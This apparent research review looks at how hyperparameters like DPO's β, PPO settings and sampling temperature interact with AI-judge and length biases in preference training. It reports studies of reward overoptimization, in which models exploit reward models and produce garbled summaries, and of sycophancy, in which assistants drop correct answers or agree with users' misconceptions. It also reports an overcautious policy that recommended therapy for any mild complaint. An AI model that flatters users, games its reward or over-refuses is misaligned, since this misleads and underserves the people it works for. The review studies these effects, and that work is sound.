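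With a large β, DPO may simply stop learning too soon, so the table doesn't necessarily mean that the judge favors weakly regularized models. At β = 0.8, the loss implies a 90% preference once the gap between its two logarithms is only 2.7 nats, a tiny change in a response hundreds of tokens long.

Qu and colleagues' method addresses this problem by relaxing the penalty as the policy drifts. In each batch, it measures the average gap m between the two logarithms and adjusts β to keep β · m near a target, usually 0.4. If the gap grows to 40 nats, β falls to about 0.01. This keeps the loss from flattening out, however far the policy has moved. The method did better than ordinary DPO at every starting value of β, at least by AI-judge win rate. Starting from 0.8, it reached 15.2%, compared with 6.6% for ordinary DPO, and starting from 0.01 it reached 22.7%.

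Pan and colleagues show what a small β permits when training does run to completion. Assume that the chosen and rejected responses in the data are independent draws from distributions π₊ and π₋. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · ( π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x) )^(1/β)

Suppose a response is 5% more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. At β = 0.04, DPO would multiply its relative probability by 1.05²⁵, or about 3.4. At β = 0.01, the factor would be 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A slight tendency in the data, even an unintended one, could therefore dominate the model's answers. Real training runs stop well before reaching such factors, which is probably why β values of 0.01 are usable.

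Other sweeps don't favor the smallest β. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated their nine configurations on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, a β of 0.04, the largest tested, gave the best average across all benchmarks for every model from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback and found 0.01 best. The studies used different models and scores, and Qu and colleagues tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.05, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show that the preference dataset alone doesn't determine the best β.

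In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found that the best β and the best learning rate both fell between the lowest and highest values tested. They used DPO to train a model to recognize which of two answers a set of retrieved documents supports better, and whether declining to answer would be better still. With β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the model's accuracy was 70.1%, 71.8%, 73.7% and 72.9%. They attribute the lower accuracy at 0.01 to the model forgetting some of its earlier training.

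This evidence is limited because the sweep used one random seed and 373 test pairs, most of them unrelated to law. With that many pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the difference between the best and worst β is about 13 pairs. The model also only assigned probabilities to existing answers, so the test could not have revealed the kind of drift that appears in a chatbot's own writing.

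Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments are a closer match, since GPT-4 judged the policies' own summaries and rated those from policies with moderate drift best. The best β in these experiments also depended on when training stopped.

AI judges often favor a small β, but a small β also often scores best on tests without a judge. The sweeps therefore don't show that judges particularly favor weak regularization. Settling the question would take human ratings of the same set of models. *AlpacaFarm* came closest with its human and simulated versions, but the two versions used reward models with different scales.

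### Settings that fail to carry over

Developers would save a lot of compute if they could tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. In the Qwen3 sweep, this worked between some model sizes and failed between others. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01 was the best of the nine shared configurations at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, judged by all eleven benchmarks. At 4 billion it was almost the worst, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8 billion its regret was only 0.29.

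On the chat benchmarks, the two smallest models produced similar rankings of the nine configurations, as did the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Rankings also differed between model families of about the same size, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this inconsistency may be random variation between training runs, which an experiment with a single seed can't measure.

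At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best shared configuration for each of the two preference datasets, the Olmo data and UltraFeedback, was the worst for the other.

The number of updates may explain much of this reversal. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass took only 469 updates instead of 2,031. For both larger models, the best learning rate was 1 millionth on the Olmo data and 4 millionths on UltraFeedback. Multiplying each rate by the number of updates gives 0.0020 and 0.0019, so these models may have needed about the same total movement on both datasets. If so, the configuration copied from Olmo to UltraFeedback would have moved them about a quarter as far as needed, and the one copied the other way would have moved them about four times too far. This doesn't explain why the smallest model did best with 4 millionths on both datasets, or why the best β also changed. But the comparison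 varied the length of training along with the data, so the data may not be the only cause.

### How methods compare at ordinary settings

Published comparisons usually show each method at its best, but a developer with a small budget may never find the best settings. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, examined the full range of results from a grid search. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a variant of DPO that divides each logarithm in the loss by the length of the response. The project used about 86,000 GPU-hours, seven times as many as Mahadik and colleagues' study, though on older chips. A separate reward model scored the responses.

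At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO were nearly equal. SimPO's average reward was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3% higher. In direct comparisons, the best DPO model beat the best SimPO model 47.5% of the time.

DPO fell behind away from the best settings. Its win rate against SimPO dropped to 44.3% when the researchers compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's results. That drop was modest, but DPO did worse in the lower part of the range, where many runs failed to improve on the supervised model.

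How often a method fails depends partly on which settings the researchers include. Ahrabian and colleagues' DPO grid had five values of β, including 0.3 and 0.5. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that runs with values that high may learn very little. A grid from 0.005 to 0.05 could have made DPO look much more dependable. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until results leveled off or became erratic. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranges were equally fair to every method.

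The study also shows that a method's formula is a poor guide to how far a model will drift. SimPO's loss has no reference model, so nothing in it explicitly limits drift, yet the best SimPO model had a KL divergence 21% lower than the best DPO model's.

More recent comparisons also find that DPO and SimPO score similarly. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was half a point above DPO's on one of Qu and colleagues' models and 0.4 points below it on the other. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* found SimPO 1.1 points below DPO. These differences are much smaller than the effect of β. On the model where Qu and colleagues found SimPO ahead, it scored 19.7%, and DPO scored 19.2% at β = 0.01. If they had run DPO at 0.1, which Franzone and colleagues call the standard default, SimPO would have appeared to lead by 11 points.

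### Finding good settings with less compute

Random search is the simplest way to save compute. If a developer tries k configurations at random, the chance that at least one is in the top quarter is 1 − 0.75^k, which is 58% for three tries and 90% for eight. This works well when most of the top quarter is good, and less well for a method like DPO, whose results drop quickly below the best configurations.

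Developers can also stop poor runs early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of configurations after 600 updates, about 30% of training, with the final ranking on all benchmarks. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.90 for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 0.63 for the largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the configuration leading after 600 updates also finished best, whereas copying the settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given almost the worst result.

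Early rankings can be unstable. With UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with its final ranking, but by step 144 the correlation was 0.72. Early checkpoints are therefore better for dropping the weakest candidates than for picking a winner. Early rankings also favor settings that learn quickly, and a run with a small β can lead early and then decline.

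Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings. Mahadik and colleagues tested four such methods in simulation. They fitted smooth surfaces to their recorded results and had each method search those surfaces. With compute for about sixteen full runs, the most consistent method beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the chat score. Random search reached about one standard deviation above average. Gains were largest for the two biggest models and almost absent at 1.7 billion parameters. With compute for only two runs, no method detectably beat random search, because the methods had too few results to learn from.

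These methods find high-scoring settings faster, whatever the score measures. If some settings score well because of a bias in the judge, a better search will also find those settings sooner.

### Sampling temperature

Mahadik and colleagues kept the sampling temperature fixed for each benchmark while varying the training settings, and Ahrabian and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout. But temperature can even change which of two models ranks higher.

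Suppose two models can give either a good or a bad answer to each prompt. A judge prefers a good answer to the baseline's 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Model A gives the good answer with probability 0.6 on every prompt. Model B gives it with probability 0.9 on 60% of prompts and 0.3 on the rest. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1.

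| Temperature | Model A's win rate | Model B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.0% | **56.4%** |
| 0.5 | **57.7%** | 56.2% |
| 0 | **70.0%** | 54.0% |

At temperature 0, A is always right and B is always wrong on 40% of the prompts. A's win rate rises by 16 points and B loses its lead, although neither model has changed. The example is invented, and real models choose among far more than two answers.

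Temperature also interacts with β. Applied to whole responses, a temperature of T turns the exact solution of the training objective into

π(y|x)^(1/T) proportional to π₀(y|x)^(1/T) · exp( r(x, y) / (βT) )

Halving the temperature strengthens the effect of reward as much as halving β would, and it also sharpens the reference model's distribution. Real systems apply temperature one token at a time, so this is only approximate. Still, it suggests that a model trained with a fairly large β can behave more like one trained with a smaller β at a low temperature. The best β in a sweep scored at temperature 0 may therefore differ from the best β in one scored at temperature 1.

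In the Qwen3 sweep, the models wrote their AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard answers at temperature 0 and their Elo answers at 0.6, yet the three benchmarks' rankings of the configurations were positively correlated at every model size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between Arena-Hard and Elo was 0.95. Temperatures in this range probably don't reorder configurations very often, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways and none used a temperature as high as 1. The judge for the Elo ratings also sampled its verdicts at 0.6, so repeating the evaluation on the same model would give a slightly different rating.

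Temperature affects DPO training through the preference pairs. If developers build pairs by sampling several responses and ranking them, a temperature of 0 gives identical responses, so there is no preference to learn. Raising the temperature makes the responses vary more, which improves the best one up to a point and makes the worst one worse. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the best one matters more. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was the worst available, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised their model's length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was the best available, changing the quality of the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Developers who sample pairs should therefore probably choose the temperature that gives the best top response rather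 than the widest gap. This is an inference, because the experiment varied response quality directly rather than through temperature.

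## Sweeps that measure response length

Excessive length is the easiest fault to measure in a high-scoring model. A program can count words exactly, whereas measuring flattery or false confidence usually takes another judge, which may have its own biases. Excessive length is also a likely fault, because raters, reward models and AI judges all tend to rate longer answers higher.

A small preference for longer responses in the training data can make a model's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human ratings of dialogue. The preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long.

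### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model was told to write a better and a worse reply. The longer response was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs.

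The researchers separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting responses into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each band. Length explains little of the gain within a band. The rest of the gain came from responses shifting into longer bands.

They also trained models on a reward that depended only on response length. It was highest at a target length and fell in proportion to the distance from it. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters then compared each model with the supervised model it started from, which scores 50% by definition.

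| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Mean tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained responses from both models. With the KL coefficient tripled, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, which is still small. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit before training, so PPO could gain less by extending them.

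The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. With 500 prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences are too small to interpret. But the simulated raters' preferences didn't depend on length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave answers averaging 141 tokens, longer than those from the length-only reward, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length-only reward without a KL penalty gave answers averaging 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

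The researchers chose their PPO settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.04, by reward and downstream evaluation. Both scores were probably higher for longer answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.12 cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed length on the other two datasets. It lowered the reward on all three, and simulated raters preferred the resulting models to the standard ones only 43% to 45% of the time. A developer using either score would have rejected the higher coefficient, even on WebGPT, where it removed most of the growth in length.

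Better data sometimes helped more than a different setting. The researchers removed Stack pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. PPO then produced 148-token answers, shorter than the supervised model's, and simulated raters preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same treatment barely weakened the link between reward and length.

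### A grid plotted as score against length

*ODIN* (2024) reports a much larger search over PPO settings, with length measured for every model. The experimenters started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained a reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. They then varied five settings:

- three learning rates, from 0.5 to 2 millionths
- four values of β, from 0.0025 to 0.02
- three limits on PPO's clipping
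- three batch-reuse settings, in which the policy wrote 32, 64 or 256 responses before training on them 32 at a time
- three reward-clipping settings, which capped the reward at 2, capped it at 4 or left it uncapped

A full grid has 324 combinations, and each run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs. Some runs with the smallest β were not finished.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's answers. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of prompts won minus the percentage lost, so a model that wins 45%, loses 30% and ties on the rest scores 65. GPT-4's instructions listed "level of details" among the qualities to rate, so some of its preference for long answers may have come from those instructions.

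The experimenters plotted win score against average response length and looked at the Pareto front, rather than ranking models by win score. A run is on the front if no other run scores at least as high with answers at least as short. The six runs below are invented.

| Run (invented) | PPO clipping | Mean length in tokens | Win score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loose | 215 | 54 |
| 2 | Loose | 240 | 60 |
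| 3 | Loose | 330 | **68** |
| 4 | Tight | 210 | 57 |
| 5 | Tight | 235 | 63 |
| 6 | Tight | 270 | 61 |

Run 3 has the highest score, so a developer ranking by score would choose loose clipping. Runs 3, 4 and 5 form the front, and run 6 is off it because run 5 scored higher with shorter answers. Tight clipping scores 3 points higher at about 210 tokens and at about 240, so it appears to be the better setting at those lengths. The front doesn't show whether run 3 is better than run 5, because that depends on whether readers have any use for the extra 95 tokens.

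In the real grid, a larger β prevented excessive growth in length but also lowered the win score. With reward clipping, β made little difference at lengths near the starting model's.

Tighter PPO clipping raised the front by about 2.5 points. That is small compared with the standard error of a single win score from 300 prompts, which is nearly 5 points, but a pattern across many runs on the same prompts is more reliable than one comparison. With reward clipping on, the pattern disappeared, and the tightest and loosest PPO limits both did better than the middle one.

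More batch reuse tended to produce longer answers, and lower scores at lengths near the starting model's. The experimenters had expected reuse to slow the growth in length, because it meant training on responses from a slightly older policy that had learned fewer bad habits. Reward clipping helped at some thresholds, but only with careful tuning.

Tuning all the settings together gave the best results, but the experimenters found no simple rule for doing so. The effect of one setting often depended on another.

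Changing the reward model worked better than tuning. ODIN's reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the human comparisons, while extra loss terms push the length output to correlate with length and the quality output not to. PPO then uses only the quality output. This reduced the reward's rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

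The new reward model gave a higher front than the ordinary one at all lengths above 210 tokens, even though the experimenters tried more settings for the ordinary one, including length penalties. Any luck from the larger search would have favored the ordinary reward model.

Eight college students also compared models matched for length, using 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred the ODIN models at all three lengths tested. The ODIN reward model was still biased toward longer responses, however. When people had preferred the shorter of two responses, it scored that response higher 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing.

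Park and colleagues made a similar comparison for DPO, using β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Smaller values gave longer answers. They then added a term to the loss that counts a response's length in its favor, so the model learns less from pairs in which the chosen response is longer. With this term, models trained at a small β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but had significantly higher GPT-4 win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Length therefore doesn't explain all of the advantage a small β often has with AI judges.

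### Length-controlled win rates

A length-controlled win rate reduces the comparison to a single number again. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, where γ is that difficulty and ψ is the model's sensitivity to it. Because tanh flattens out, making an already long answer longer has less and less effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers drop the φ term and average the resulting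 probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so that θ and ψ are zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. The regression predicts that it wins 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the length term.

Correcting for length made the benchmark harder to game. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, for concise or detailed answers, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

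Rankings also moved closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Many of the models that lost the most were open models with preference training. One DPO model, which also used best-of-16 sampling, fell eight places. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. Developers may have been choosing such models partly by the uncorrected score.

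The correction doesn't cover formatting, tone, expressed confidence or a judge's preference for its own writing. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this with human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adding counts of headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less. Tone and confidence are harder to add because they are harder to count.

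Response length can still affect the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model that can write to a requested length. Changing the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, which the paper presents as a way to manipulate the score.

The correction can also create new weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only the best ones intact. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A change to the regression lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the example shows that the correction can treat low scores for short answers as length bias even when the answers are bad.

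### Sixteen configurations scored both ways

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, reported both raw and length-controlled win rates for a sweep of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. They compared DPO with AdaDPO, their variant that increases the weight on the chosen response as the model comes to favor it, up to a ceiling. They ran both methods with the same 16 combinations of learning rate (3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6) and β (0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

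AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 configurations, but the higher raw win rate in only nine. A developer comparing raw win rates would have seen almost no consistent difference between the methods. If the methods were equally good and the configurations independent, a split of 13 to 3 or wider would happen about 2% of the time. The configurations share their data and test prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

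The best DPO run had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, and the best AdaDPO run had 48.3%. Chen and colleagues chose both runs by their scores on the same benchmark they reported, so both figures are probably somewhat high. On Arena-Hard, which they did not correct for length, DPO was ahead by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

Answers here became slightly shorter after preference training, from an average of 1,976 characters to 1,933 for the best DPO run and 1,908 for the best AdaDPO run. Raw win rates rose from 28.8% to 44.5% and 46.1%, respectively. Longer answers therefore can't explain these gains, whereas Singhal and colleagues found that length explained much of the reward gain in older models.

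In 14 of the 16 configurations, the length-controlled win rate exceeded the raw one by more with AdaDPO, which Chen and colleagues also treat as a sign of reduced length bias. But the baseline's answers are longer than these models' answers, so the length correction should raise the models' scores, and raise them more when their answers are shorter. The larger gap may largely reflect that AdaDPO's answers were usually shorter.

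A separate test at β = 0.01 shows how the choice of score affects a ranking of settings. It varied AdaDPO's ceiling and, for each value, kept whichever of two learning rates had the higher length-controlled win rate.

| Ceiling | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7% | 37.3% | 1,772 |
| 2 | **44.2%** | **42.7%** | 1,941 |
| 2.5 | 40.5% | 37.5% | 1,867 |
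| 3 | 41.6% | 37.8% | 1,838 |
| 4 | 39.8% | 37.1% | 1,881 |
| 5 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 1,886 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 34.8% | 1,979 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.89 and the same winner. However, a ceiling of 2 beats a ceiling of 1.5 by 5.4 points on the raw score and by only 0.5 on the length-controlled score. A developer who wanted shorter answers could choose 1.5 with almost no loss on the length-controlled score.

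### Are longer answers sometimes better?

Longer answers can win because they contain more of what the reader needs. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this with a GPT-4 judge in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. Repeating an answer three times made it lose to the original more often than it won, and so did adding broad, unrelated detail. Asking for a more thorough answer made it win more often. The judge seemed to favor answers with more information, which were longer as a result.

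More recent judges also respond to completeness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all five judges tested chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when it was more complete. Most also had some general preference for length, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one group of answer sheets averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, and their average scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868). Length seemed to matter only because fuller answers met more criteria. However, a different model wrote each group, so better content may have offset a penalty for shorter answers.

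The length-control regression estimates φ separately for each model, from whether the model does better on prompts where its answers are relatively long. That pattern could come from a judge that prefers padding or from a model whose longer answers are more complete. The regression can't separate these two effects, so it removes both.

If the judge's preference for length is partly justified, the fair win rate lies between the raw and length-controlled rates. Suppose a model's advantage is 0.6 on the regression's scale, of which 0.4 comes from length, and half of that 0.4 reflects information readers want. The raw win rate is then 65%, the length-controlled rate is 55%, and the fair rate is 60%.

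Correcting the reward used in training can do more harm than correcting an evaluation score, because the model adapts to the correction. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who checked only reward and length would have missed both changes. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models tend to score lower anyway.

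Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter ones.

Some recent reward models are already biased against length on mathematics problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. One 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI did so 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was wordy. An older model had the opposite bias, scoring the correct solution higher 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy. A correction designed for the older model would make the newer one worse.

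There is still a strong case for some correction. Readers don't always want more information, and Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 chose a long answer while people chose a short one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 judges preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Length-controlled scores also match Chatbot Arena better, which suggests that GPT-4 valued length more than people did.

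But it doesn't show that people place no value on length, since Arena voters favored longer answers too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the better content that may come with it. For example, explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They propose randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

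## Experiments with human raters: preference, flattery and persuasion

Simulations with a gold judge can't show how people react to a policy overtrained on a proxy score. Several studies have tested this with human raters. In some, raters noticed the decline and marked the policy down, but in others, training made wrong answers more convincing and raters approved of them more often.

### Human ratings at different strengths of optimization

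In an early test of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO policies against one reward model with a range of KL coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the predicted preference rose.

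The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. For a post about a landlord who hadn't fixed a broken fridge, the policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "now please pls halp". The summary still conveys the gist of the post, but anyone who read a few of these samples would have rejected the policy.

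The plea for help probably came from a quirk of the reward model. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. The project's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the question 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so about a quarter of the time. The policy that wrote the fridge summary was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model.

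Labelers also rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally when the two had the same average reward, even though PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues later found a similar result with their gold judge.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic looked for overoptimization in a chatbot. Like Mukobi and colleagues, they trained two reward models on separate halves of their human comparisons. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first reward model and scored the same responses with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the first model giving higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization.

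The two reward models could share mistakes, so this test isn't conclusive. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to chat with pairs of checkpoints and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, where a reward difference of 1 should equal about 174 points. The ratings rose considerably during training, but by less than the reward model predicted.

Much of the shortfall came from a difference in the conversations, not from the policy exploiting its reward model. The predictions were based on stored conversations in which the policy wrote only the last reply, but with crowdworkers, the checkpoints wrote every reply. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its scores accounted for a large part of the gap. Scoring checkpoints on stored conversations can therefore overstate the gains from training even if the reward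 model judges each reply well.

Bai and colleagues also saw that, at an earlier stage, many of their policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness. A single average reward would not have revealed this imbalance.

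As policies improve, choosing between them gets harder. Bai and colleagues' reward model matched crowdworkers' preferences on 74% of pairs of responses from their early models, but on only 67% of pairs from their later RLHF models. People may have the same difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 71% of pairs from a supervised model and 60% of pairs from an RLHF model, although the second figure has a standard error of about 6 points. Developers may therefore need more human ratings to compare the last few candidates in a sweep than early tests suggest.

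### Why one simulated rater missed the decline

In *AlpacaFarm*, the decline appeared with human raters and with a noisy simulated pool, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers suspected that inconsistent judgments explained the difference, so they measured how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

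The noisy pool contained 13 simulated raters, and the researchers reversed 25% of its verdicts at random. A response that should win with probability p then wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so every win probability moves halfway toward 50%. Detecting a given preference takes about four times as many comparisons. With a fixed number of comparisons, the reward model learns more errors for PPO to exploit. Random reversals alone seemed to produce some overoptimization, and the effect was strongest when the researchers combined them with the 13 different raters.

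The GPT-4 prompt's consistent labels still produced a better model than the noisy pool's labels. When people compared the results with an older OpenAI model's, PPO trained on the GPT-4 prompt's labels won 50% of the time. PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43%, about the same as the supervised model's 44%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. But the GPT-4 prompt was a worse guide than the noisy pool to when training on human labels should stop.

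### Raters and agreeable wrong answers

People noticed the garbled summaries. Flattery is harder to notice, because the reader often shares the belief that the model is endorsing.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first tested five released assistants trained with human feedback. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

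To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also raised that chance.

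A six-point advantage is small in one comparison, but optimization can magnify it. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. If two responses differed in nothing else, the exact solution of the training objective would make the favored one 11 times as likely as the other at a β of 0.1, and about 120 times at 0.05.

Real responses differ in many ways at once, and optimization had mixed measured effects on flattery. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the model repeated such mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they said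 they liked it. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the opposite results on repeated mistakes may not be due to the choice between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions, each with a short correction, a fuller correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model preferred the agreeing response to the short correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts as chosen by another reward model, while the short correction explained nothing. The reward model usually preferred the fuller correction to the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing response 45% of the time.

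Five crowdworkers also compared each response that agreed with a misconception to the fuller correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. A user who believed a misconception might have been more likely to prefer the response that agreed with it.

Choosing responses by reward-model score left much of the flattery in place. The researchers drew 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model instructed to agree with users, then kept the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still flattering about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same responses would have cut this to about 25%. A truthful response was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model picked one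 for only a third of those.

### When stronger selection raises flattery

The covariance rule could explain mixed results like these, if flattering responses earn more reward on some prompts and less on others.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

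The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher, and applied best-of-n to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the model agreed with users more often on prompts where agreement had earned more reward, and less often where correction had. Some such pattern was to be expected, because the researchers used reward scores both to predict the change and to select the responses. However, the reward gap measured on one model's responses also predicted the direction of change for another's, which is more informative.

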